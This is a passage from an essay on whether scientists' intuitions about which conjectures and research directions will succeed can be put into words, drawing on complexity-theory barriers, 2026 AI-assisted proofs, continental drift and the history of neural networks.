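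So mathematicians have made explicit much of their intuition about which conjectures are true, at least in this area. But the model is almost no help in judging approaches to a proof. For example, knowing roughly how many twin primes to expect does not suggest how to prove that there are infinitely many.

### Proving that a method cannot work

Computer scientists have made some negative judgements about approaches completely explicit. Their most famous question is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Checking a completed sudoku is quick, for example, but filling in a very large one may not be. In a 2019 poll by William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought that P and NP differ.

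In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that a large family of arguments could never settle whether P equals NP. Many arguments about computers rely only on running one program inside another and observing the result, so they still hold if every computer is given an *oracle*, a device that answers one type of question in a single step. Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. An argument that held with every oracle would have to reach the same conclusion for both, and it would be wrong for one of them.

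In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier. Many researchers hoped to show that some NP problem needs very large circuits by finding a property that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich considered those properties that many random functions have and that a computer can test efficiently from a complete table of a function's values. Such a test could distinguish random functions from the imitations used in cryptography, which small circuits can compute. If those imitations are as secure as cryptographers think, no such test exists and the approach fails.

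These results give a checkable reason for saying "that will never work." A judge can ask someone who proposes a proof where it would break down if every computer had an oracle. If the proposer can't answer, the proof probably fails. But each barrier excludes only the methods it describes. In 1990 computer scientists proved an important theorem, IP = PSPACE, by a method that does not work with every oracle, so the first barrier was not a reason to give up altogether. A barrier also doesn't show which of the remaining methods is best, and in most fields nobody has proved a comparable result.

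### Explaining each step of a proof

A published proof usually convinces readers that a statement is true without showing how anyone found the proof. Timothy Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, wants to change this. In 2022 he announced a project to write *motivated proofs*, in which every step is a natural response to the problem at that point.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a good illustration. The usual version starts with any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds one. The new number leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors are not on the list. This is convincing, but readers can't see from it why anyone would think to multiply the primes and add one.

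A motivated version begins with the aim of finding a number that no prime on the list divides. The easiest way to get a number that isn't a multiple of 3 is to add one to a multiple of 3, and the same goes for the other primes. Adding one to a common multiple of all the primes on the list does this for every prime at once, and the simplest common multiple is their product. A student who reads this version learns something that might help with the next problem.

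If mathematicians could write all proofs this way, much of their intuition about approaches would be unstated because nobody had asked for it, rather than because it couldn't be put into words. But an author who already knows the proof can make every step look natural, and nobody may have actually found the proof by that route. The reader also doesn't see the steps that seemed equally natural but led nowhere.

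### What mathematicians report about discovery

Henri Poincaré, the leading French mathematician of his day, recalled in 1908 that he had been struggling with a new family of functions when, as he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly saw that the transformations behind them were those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt completely certain and checked the proof later. He thought that his unconscious mind had tried many combinations and let through only those that appealed to his sense of beauty. But he admitted that he had sometimes felt just as certain of ideas that turned out to be false.

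In *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), Jacques Hadamard reported that most of the mathematicians he asked about their work said they did not think in words. He also described what he pictured while following Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The primes up to 11 were a confused mass, their product was a point some way off, and the product plus one was another point just beyond it. These images would not help anyone else judge the proof. But the proof is among the easiest in mathematics to write down, so a thought that occurs without words can still be expressed in them.

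William Thurston gave better evidence that papers leave something out. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and published them in the usual style. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalled that others then left the field. He partly blamed his papers, which relied on a way of thinking that few readers shared. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put more effort into teaching people how he thought, and that field flourished. He was able to pass the knowledge on, but it took far more conversation than a proof requires.

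In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves. Bessis says one of his own best theorems is shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right, and that the preliminaries are even easier. Presumably much of the achievement lay in choosing the preliminaries, and a reader who checks each line wouldn't notice that.

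Terence Tao divides mathematical education into three stages. Beginners rely on loose intuition, students learn to prove everything carefully, and experienced mathematicians return to intuition but can turn it into a proof when they need to. Someone at the last stage can often show that a step is valid, but may not be able to explain why they tried that step and not another.

A whole research programme may depend on that kind of choice. In January 1967 Robert Langlands wrote Weil a long letter proposing deep connections between the symmetries of equations and highly symmetric functions called *automorphic forms*. He asked Weil to read it as "pure speculation" or throw it away. Mathematicians have since proved important parts of what became the Langlands programme, and Andrew Wiles used one case to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The letter fits Polanyi's account of a scientist sensing a connection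 he can't yet demonstrate, but Langlands drew on his own calculations and stated the connection precisely enough for others to test. His direction was legible to Weil and a few dozen specialists, but to hardly anyone else.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. They released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof ran to about 17 million lines and that Rubinstein's independent checks found no errors. Most number theorists had therefore been right that the hypothesis was true.

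Mathematicians had been much less hopeful about proving the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* appeared in May 2026. In August, Claude proved a related result about the proportion of zeros on the critical line, after 650 failed ideas. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. In early October, OpenAI announced a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker statement that keeps all the zeros within a fixed distance of the line. Tim Santens, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete science fiction". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked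 this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said on a podcast that October that the full hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and that he expected further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Tao had also said in March that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, but that leaves open whether it made a new connection.

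The general idea behind the proof was an old one. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove Weil's theorem about curves over finite fields. He constructed a function that equals zero at every point he wanted to count, and does so many times over. If the function has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, and each of N points accounts for M of them, then

N × M ≤ D, so N ≤ D / M

The more times the function vanishes at each point, the tighter the limit on the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because counting repeated zeros requires differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge directed the work towards a setting where a similar trick might succeed. Claude then replaced the repeated zeros with a long chain of *theta lifts*, which are operations that turn one automorphic form into another.

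Mathematicians had long thought that Weil's theorem might show them how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis*, a survey from February 2026, describes how Weil compared the solved and unsolved cases to parallel texts on the Rosetta Stone. Mathematicians had found a promising analogy but couldn't see how to use it, and arguing for it would not have told anyone what to do next.

The finished proof does not help much with that yet, either. Colleagues of Alpöge soon shortened it to about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein began a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions that it does not prove outright. Anyone with enough computing power can confirm that the hypothesis is true, but it will take longer to gain the kind of understanding that Thurston valued.

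### Erdős's unit-distance conjecture

The experts did worse on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

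In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians explain the proof and comment on it. They write that most experts had believed the conjecture. Gowers, one of the nine, says he had believed it because it implied another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many different distances n points must have, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved almost completely. He therefore expected that somebody would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too.

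This is Pólya's basic pattern, and it made a false statement more credible. The pattern wasn't at fault, because it only changes the odds. Suppose someone had given the unit-distance conjecture a 70% chance and the other conjecture a 90% chance. Guth and Katz's proof should have raised the chance of the first to 78%, which still leaves plenty of reason to look for a counterexample.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, adds that Erdős was probably encouraged as decades passed without anyone improving on his grid. But because people believed Erdős, they mostly tried to prove the conjecture, so the lack of a counterexample was weaker evidence than it seemed. Experiments with small sets of points would not have helped much. In one explicit version of the disproof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^(1+ε) was twice as large as n.

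The successful approach had also looked unpromising, and Will Sawin can state exactly why. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some circles pass through many grid points. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a circle of radius √65 around one grid point passes through 16 others. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes each of those distances equal to 1. Erdős got more pairs of points at distance 1 by using numbers with more prime factors.

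A natural next step is to replace a + bi with a more complicated number system. Sawin shows that any one system gives essentially the same gain as Erdős's, so there seems no reason to try a sequence of them. The AI model instead kept the primes fixed and used systems of increasingly high *degree*, in which each number needs more and more coordinates. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of increasing the degree, but he didn't pursue it because it was "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

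The model's reasoning includes an argument for its direction: the best arrangements might come from algebraic numbers of enormous degree, this could be a source of counterexamples, and so "Number fields deserve a closer look." A judge could follow that argument, but an opponent with Sawin's calculation would have had a more exact one against it, and in April 2026 a careful judge might well have preferred the opponent's. The reasoning also covers many other ideas, most of which presumably had equally good arguments.

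Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits of information and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

because an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ possible series. The first hint for this problem is to look for a counterexample. That would be one bit if proof and disproof were equally likely. For someone who gives disproof a 5% chance, it is worth log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. The next hint is to generalise Erdős's grid, and a third, from Sawin, is to try number fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. Gowers guesses that the full series would be fairly short.

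Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the nine mathematicians and their colleagues could have found the counterexample a month earlier if they had worked on it together, but they had no particular reason to try. On this view, anyone could have expressed the missing research taste in two or three sentences, but without being able to show beforehand that they were the right ones.

### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

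In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. They can also require the stretching to be smooth, with no corners or creases. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere in the first sense also matches it in the second. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the central theorem and six papers on exotic spheres, which match only in the first sense.

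Topologists had been divided about this conjecture. Many expected it to be false, because ordinary four-dimensional space has infinitely many exotic versions and it would have been surprising if the sphere had none. But proposed exotic spheres kept turning out to be ordinary. In a 2010 paper, Michael Freedman, Robert Gompf, Kim Morrison and Kevin Walker planned to test a well-known family of candidates with *Khovanov homology*, a method from knot theory. Six days after they first posted the paper, Selman Akbulut proved that the whole family was ordinary. The four wrote that this made the conjecture seem more plausible, but that their method could still work on other examples.

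The experts were right about the method. Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that OpenAI gave two disproofs, one of which uses Khovanov homology through tools that Morrison later developed with Walker and Paul Wedrich. The Lean proof covers the other disproof, which uses *monopoles*, solutions to equations from physics. Nobody had formalised the Khovanov disproof when Morrison wrote, but the experts had picked out that approach and given reasons for it 16 years earlier, when they had no example on which it worked.

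### How good the intuitions were

Three famous problems are too few to measure anyone's judgement. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 78 of the 372 results OpenAI released in October were counterexamples, a similar share (21%).

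If mathematicians usually phrase a problem as the statement they believe, they seem to be right about four times in five. This estimate is rough because some problems have no expected answer, and experts may have predicted a counterexample, as many did for the four-dimensional sphere. Unsolved problems could also have a different proportion of false statements.

The same results are weaker evidence of whether mathematicians judge approaches well. Many of the successful ideas were already familiar but were applied in new places. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a favourite trick of his, from two recent papers in his field, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He knew the trick but had not thought of using it there. Bloom writes that AI often succeeds by persevering with approaches that a person might dismiss as not worth the time.

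An approach can be a bad use of a person's time and still work. Suppose a problem has 100 possible approaches, each with an independent 2% chance of working. A mathematician with time for five has about a 10% chance of success, while a machine that tries them all has an 87% chance. If one of the 100 works, the mathematician who called it unpromising was not mistaken. To check whether such estimates are accurate, we would need to know how often approaches judged unpromising fail. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, but Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published summaries of the attempts for only ten.

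One success can quickly change which approaches look promising. The Decoder reports that within a week of the unit-distance disproof, people had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. A paper from the same month, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), cites the remarks by Alon and colleagues. Sawin analyzed how the technique would work on two related problems and found serious obstacles. For the distinct-distances problem, each useful prime brings a much smaller gain than in the unit-distance disproof, and forcing enough primes to be useful makes the number system too unwieldy. Other mathematicians can check those calculations without waiting for someone to try the approach and fail.

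## Continental drift and neural networks: directions that lost the argument and won later

In mathematics, a proof or a counterexample eventually ends an argument about a conjecture. In other sciences, supporters of a research direction can lose an argument and be vindicated decades later, as Polanyi was with his theory of adsorption. This also happened with continental drift and neural networks. The supporters of both had published their main reasons long before they won, so these cases don't show that some scientists can sense a good direction without being able to defend it.

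### Wegener's evidence

Around Christmas 1910, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener noticed in an atlas that the coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together. According to Discover's *Continental Drift*, he thought it improbable that the continents had moved apart until he learned the next autumn that fossils in West Africa and Brazil were nearly identical.

Geologists already had an explanation for such fossils. O'Hara (2018), in *Continental Drift*, describes how some had concluded as early as the 1870s that land once connected Africa, India and Australia. They assumed that this land had sunk and become ocean floor. This fitted the theory that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, its crust wrinkling and collapsing like the skin of a drying apple.

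By the early twentieth century, three findings had undermined that theory, as the historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*. The folded rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians implied far more shrinkage than cooling could produce. Physicists had discovered that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. Gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material, a principle called *isostasy*, so a continent can't simply sink to the ocean floor.

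Wegener's main argument was that the continents must have moved sideways, because the fossils showed that they had once been joined and isostasy showed that the land between them could not have sunk. He also cited matching rock formations and traces of ancient ice sheets in countries that are now hot. A judge with no training in geology could follow all of this.

Some of Wegener's evidence was bad. He relied on old longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by tens of metres a year, about a thousand times the actual rate.

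### The missing force

Wegener also could not say what moved the continents. He suggested the drag of the tides and a slight force towards the equator caused by the Earth's flattened shape. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak. Holmes gives the figures in *Radioactivity and Earth movements*. The force towards the equator is at most about 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, or a two-hundredth of normal air pressure. The tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger to move the continents, and a force that strong would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. According to the Linda Hall Library, Jeffreys's 1924 book gave drift one paragraph in an appendix and called it "impossible".

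Jeffreys was right about both forces, but this did not show that the continents had stayed still. Geologists had accepted ice ages without agreeing on their cause. Wegener admitted in 1929 that drift still lacked an adequate explanation, in a passage that NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* quotes: "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared."

Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, had already proposed a better force in a lecture in January 1928. He accepted Jeffreys's figures and looked for a source of energy inside the Earth. In his account, radioactive elements heat the layer beneath the crust, now called the mantle. Hot material rises under a continent, spreads out and pulls the continent apart, carrying the pieces with it before sinking further away.

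Earthquake waves seemed to show that the mantle was too rigid to flow. Holmes answered that a material can be rigid when shaken quickly and still flow under slow, steady pressure. He admitted that his treatment was "almost entirely qualitative" and that somebody still had to work out the physics.

### What American geologists objected to

In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on continental drift in New York. Its organiser, the Dutch oil geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured the theory, but several speakers attacked it. Rollin Chamberlin called it a hypothesis of the "foot-loose type", meaning that inconvenient facts did not constrain it. Edward Berry thought Wegener had fallen into "auto-intoxication" and mistaken an idea for a fact. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* collects such remarks, including Harry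 Fielding Reid's 1922 objection that science advances by short steps from observations, not by guessing a cause and deducing its consequences.

Historians often treat the symposium as the moment when Americans turned against drift. Newman (1995) disputes this in *American Intransigence*, noting that Americans had already discussed drift extensively. He also argues that the critics' papers were not good enough to justify rejecting every version of the theory.

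Oreskes says the usual explanation for the rejection of continental drift, that nobody had a convincing force to move the continents, is false. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, yet opposition continued, above all in the United States. She gives three other reasons for the opposition.

American geologists resisted continental drift partly because of their view of scientific method. They were taught to weigh several working hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have picked a theory first and then looked for support.

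American geologists also rejected drift because of their view of isostasy, the idea that the crust floats. John Pratt had supposed that high ground consists of lighter rock, whereas George Airy supposed that it is thicker and has deep roots, like an iceberg. American surveyors used Pratt's version to make very accurate predictions across the whole country. Their success showed that the crust floats, but Americans came to see it as support for Pratt in particular. Drift would squeeze and thicken the crust, which conflicted with Pratt's version.

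The third was the principle that geologists should interpret the past by what happens now. For example, they inferred ancient climates from fossil animals. If continents had moved, the present arrangement of land, sea and climate was only one of many, and such inferences were much less secure.

If Oreskes is right, many American geologists cited the missing force as a reason to reject drift, but it wasn't their main reason. The objection resembles the supervisor's complaint about too few examples, because answering it changed few minds. Someone defending drift in 1930 would have done better to argue about Pratt's and Airy's models of isostasy than about forces.

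Her account explains why Americans were more hostile to drift than Europeans were, but it doesn't explain as well why so few Europeans adopted it. Fano and Macchia write in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that little more than half a century ago only a few scientists thought drift worth attention even as a working hypothesis. Some accounts that Pellegrini (2019) reviews explain this by the lack of a convincing mechanism and the difficulty of testing drift with the techniques of the time.

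Experience may have mattered too. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* points out that few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the best evidence lay. Firsthand experience of that evidence is the closest thing in this case to knowledge that argument couldn't convey. But the South African geologist Alexander du Toit described the evidence at length in a 1937 book, which had little effect in North America. By then most American geologists had accepted a proposal by Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis that narrow strips of land had risen between the continents and later sunk, although the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain.

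### Magnetic rocks and the sea floor

Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as they form. The field is level at the equator and vertical at the magnetic poles, so its tilt gives the latitude at which a rock formed:

tan(tilt) = 2 × tan(latitude)

A rock whose magnetization tilts 49° from the horizontal formed about 30° from the equator, wherever it is now. In the 1950s, British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found that old rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Many geophysicists at first thought that the poles had wandered, but then rocks of the same age should point to the same pole on every continent. Comparisons with India and Australia suggested that the rocks pointed to different poles, and that the continents had moved.

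The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's currents, proposing that they drive the crust apart at mid-ocean ridges and pull it down at deep trenches. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, saw how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field has often reversed. If lava hardens at a ridge and moves away on both sides, the sea floor should carry parallel stripes of rock with normal and reversed magnetism, in the same pattern on each side of the ridge.

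Two journals rejected Morley's paper in 1963. But the US Navy had been paying for surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War, and by 1966 the data had confirmed the stripes. Within two years geophysicists had described the whole crust as a set of moving plates.

Neither the magnetic studies nor the naval surveys had begun as tests of drift. The new evidence settled the dispute, but it largely confirmed what Wegener and du Toit had already published, and geologists now generally accept Holmes's explanation. American geologists had undervalued the reasons the losing side gave.

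### What Minsky and Papert proved

The opponents of neural networks had a mathematical proof. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the *perceptron*, a machine that learns to recognise patterns by adding up evidence. Each of its detectors examines part of a picture X and gives an answer φ, either 0 or 1. The machine multiplies each answer by a weight α, and its own answer is yes if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

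α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ

Training adjusts the weights and the threshold but leaves the detectors alone.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) asked what a perceptron could never learn. One of their examples was whether a figure is all in one piece. They considered a perceptron whose detectors each see only a small area, and a long figure in two pieces. A certain change at the figure's left end joins the pieces, and so does a certain change at its right end, but making both changes leaves two pieces again.

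If the total for the original figure is 1 below the threshold, each change on its own must add more than 1 for the machine to get the right answer. No detector covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up. Making both changes therefore pushes the total further above the threshold than either change alone, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

Detectors that look at scattered points instead of a small area don't solve the problem. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* shows that no fixed number of points per detector is enough to test whether a figure of any size is in one piece. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a perceptron needs detectors that each look at many hundreds of points for this test. By contrast, three points per detector are enough to tell whether a figure has any dents.

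Minsky and Papert also had experimental evidence. Perhaps a hundred groups had tried perceptrons, which usually did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the problems got harder. Making the machines larger rarely helped much.

The proofs did not cover networks in which several layers learn. An extra layer can solve the problem of the two ends, because one unit can detect when at least one end has changed, another can detect when both have, and the output can subtract the second from the first. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train the middle layers.

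The book contains no comparable theorem about these networks. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Minsky and Papert report "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's attractions, such as its simple structure and its learning theorem, would carry over to many layers. But they also called supporting or rejecting this intuition an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls their judgement the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology, which seems harsh given that they presented it as an intuition for others to test.

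In this dispute, the side that won at first was the one with the unexplained hunch, and the hunch was wrong. Many readers treated it as something Minsky and Papert had proved. Almost twenty years later, Papert (1988) wrote in *One AI or Many?* that people had read their book as proving neural networks dead, when it had shown "something much less than this". He admitted to some hostility, partly because he thought networks were wasting money and effort, but said that more than half the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do.

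### Why researchers preferred support vector machines

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the missing training method, *backpropagation*, which works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error and adjusts it slightly. Papert was unimpressed, noting that one network had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn to tell whether two digits were different.

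Neural networks soon faced a stronger rival, the modern *support vector machine*. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls comparing neural networks with other methods in Paris in 1989, before she helped invent the support vector machine at Bell Labs in 1991. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, later two of the best-known advocates of neural networks, worked in the same group during the 1990s, so the two sides knew each other's work well.

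A support vector machine compares a new example x with stored training examples x₁, x₂ and so on. Its score is

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

where K measures how similar two examples are, and training chooses the numbers a and b. This training problem is *convex*, meaning that it is like finding the bottom of a bowl, and a computer can reliably find the best answer. Training a neural network is more like looking for the lowest point in a mountain range, where the search may stop in the wrong valley. Theorists could also put limits on how often a support vector machine would be wrong on new examples. These were good reasons to prefer it, and anyone with some mathematics could check them.

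Hinton recalled in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, that most serious researchers in machine learning had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt gave a similar picture in 2003, before neural networks had won the argument. Their paper, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, mentions that the organisers of a leading conference had found in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

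### The case for deep networks before 2012

Simard and colleagues nevertheless achieved the lowest error rate then known, 0.4%, on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. They used a *convolutional network*, which applies the same small detectors across an image and combines simple features into more complex ones. They also added slightly distorted copies of the digits to the training set.

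This alone was not overwhelming evidence. When both methods used a simpler distortion, the best support vector machine and the convolutional network tied at a 0.6% error rate, and the record improved on that by 20 mistakes in 10,000.

Other tests were more striking. LeCun (2006) already claimed that structured deep networks beat support vector machines and similar methods at recognising handwriting, faces and objects. The next year, LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, gave figures that included the following:

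| Test | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, without distortions | 1.4% wrong | 0.7% wrong |
| Objects on a plain background | 11.6% wrong | 5.8% wrong |
| Shifted objects on a cluttered background | 43.3% wrong | 7.8% wrong |

The advantage of convolutional networks over support vector machines was largest on the most realistic images. However, supporters of neural networks had chosen these tests and had built convolutional networks specifically for images, while most of the support vector machines in the comparison were general-purpose.

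There was also a theoretical argument for deep networks. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) accepted theorems showing that a support vector machine could in principle learn almost anything, but argued that it might need an impossibly large number of stored examples. LeCun illustrated the advantage of depth with a circuit that checks whether a string of N binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. A deep circuit needs only N − 1 simple two-input gates, while a standard two-layer circuit needs 2ᴺ⁻¹ terms. For 20 digits, the deep circuit needs 19 gates and the two-layer circuit needs 524,288 terms.

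LeCun argued that stopping in the wrong valley hardly matters in large networks, because many of the valleys are equally good. Hinton's reasons, as LeCun and Bengio reported them, were about the field's aims. He called it "defeatism" to design features by hand for each task, and "denial" to assume that existing methods could already learn everything. He recommended "optimism", which meant looking for one method that could learn most tasks with little help. LeCun (2008), in *End-to-End Learning*, told an audience that support vector machines were useful but "won't take us there".

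Some of the knowledge needed to build neural networks was harder to pass on. In his 2007 slides, LeCun mentioned the objection that "only Yann can do it" and answered it with the example of a programmer who had built such a network and described it online. Simard and colleagues thought research had slowed because people believed that training neural networks took "arcane black magic". They wrote out a simple recipe to show that it did not. The need for this practical skill probably slowed the spread of neural networks, but the skill was not the reason for believing in them, and much of it could be written down.

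The decisive result came in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. A program's answer counted as right if the correct category was among its five best guesses. The convolutional network of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, which relied on hand-designed features. Most computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

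The network's supporters had not foreseen everything. In 2007 LeCun recommended first training each layer on unlabeled images, which had cut the error on digits from 0.7% to 0.6%, but the 2012 network skipped this step. Hinton later blamed the earlier failures largely on slow computers and small datasets, which better arguments in 2007 could not have fixed. Still, LeCun and Bengio had stated the main reasons for the direction and given figures that others could check.

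### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Someone choosing a method in 2007 for a product due the next month could reasonably have picked a support vector machine. Even Bengio and LeCun conceded that existing methods often brought quick progress on particular tasks. Whether to spend the next five years on deep networks was a separate question.

The distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, which also mattered for Polanyi's theory, comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems overall, but may reasonably pursue one that has been solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it is still behind in total.

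Supporters of drift often argued that the idea was worth pursuing. Holmes asked only for "tentative adoption as a working hypothesis of unusual promise". In 1926 the American geologist Chester Longwell wrote that drift "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas" (quoted in Oreskes 2011, *Plate tectonics*). Although Jeffreys's calculation was a good reason not to accept Wegener's version, it didn't give geologists much reason to avoid working on drift at all. Americans who believed in considering several hypotheses at once could have included drift.

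It can even make sense to pursue a direction that is probably wrong. Suppose that one approach has a 60% chance of being sound and a rival has a 15% chance, that they can't both be sound, and that each team working on a sound approach has a 20% chance of making it succeed. Nine teams already work on the first approach. A tenth would add

0.6 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 1.6%

to the chance that somebody succeeds, because it matters only if the other nine fail. The same team would add 0.15 × 0.2 = 3% by working on the rival. A debate about which approach is right would send the tenth team to the wrong place.

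Supporters of almost any idea can call it promising, though, so an argument for pursuing one needs some evidence of progress. Deep networks had that evidence by 2007, as their error rates on public tests were falling. Whether drift was progressing in the 1930s is less clear, because du Toit was still adding evidence but Holmes's convection hypothesis had not yet led to any new measurement.

### Directions that stayed lost

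People who believe in a rejected idea often compare themselves with Wegener, but many rejected ideas deserved it.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported *N-rays*, a new kind of radiation that slightly brightened a faint spark. Many other scientists reported seeing the effect. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the observers still reported the rays.

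In the 1960s the Soviet chemists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin described *polywater*, a thick form of water that collected in very narrow glass tubes. Researchers published hundreds of papers on it before chemists, eventually including Deryagin, concluded that impurities caused its properties.

In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced *cold fusion*, a room-temperature nuclear reaction that seemed to heat a jar of water. Most laboratories could not reproduce it. A team funded by Google tried again for several years and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect.

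The supporters of these ideas were also experienced, confident and persistent, and they published data. In 2007 LeCun wrote, "When empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong." A defender of cold fusion could have written the same. But anyone could download the handwritten digits and test a network on them, whereas when laboratories failed to reproduce cold fusion, its defenders often said the laboratories had prepared the metal wrongly.

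Ideas fall into four groups according to what most experts thought of them and how they turned out:

| | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts rejected it | Continental drift, deep neural networks | N-rays, polywater, cold fusion |
| Most experts backed it | The search for the Higgs boson | Sunken land between the continents |

Popular histories of dissent mostly draw on the top left cell. To see why that misleads, suppose that experts judged 1,000 research directions, with these invented results:

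| | Turned out right | Turned out wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rejected it | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Experts backed it | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Success stories alone can't show how often dissenters are right, because they leave out the rejected directions that failed. A historian who studied only the 160 successes would find that experts had first rejected 40 of them, and might conclude that the experts judged badly. But another 760 rejected directions failed, so a rejected direction had only a 5% chance of being right, compared with 60% for one that the experts backed. If only 40 rejected directions had failed, a rejected direction would have had a 50% chance, and the historian would have seen the same 160 successes.

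To learn whether a dissenter's intuition adds anything, we also need to count how often it was right. Suppose someone felt strongly that the experts were wrong about 100 of the 800 rejected directions. If 5 of those 100 succeeded, the feeling was worthless, because 5% of all rejected directions succeeded. If 20 succeeded, a judge should take the feeling seriously, even though it was wrong four times out of five.

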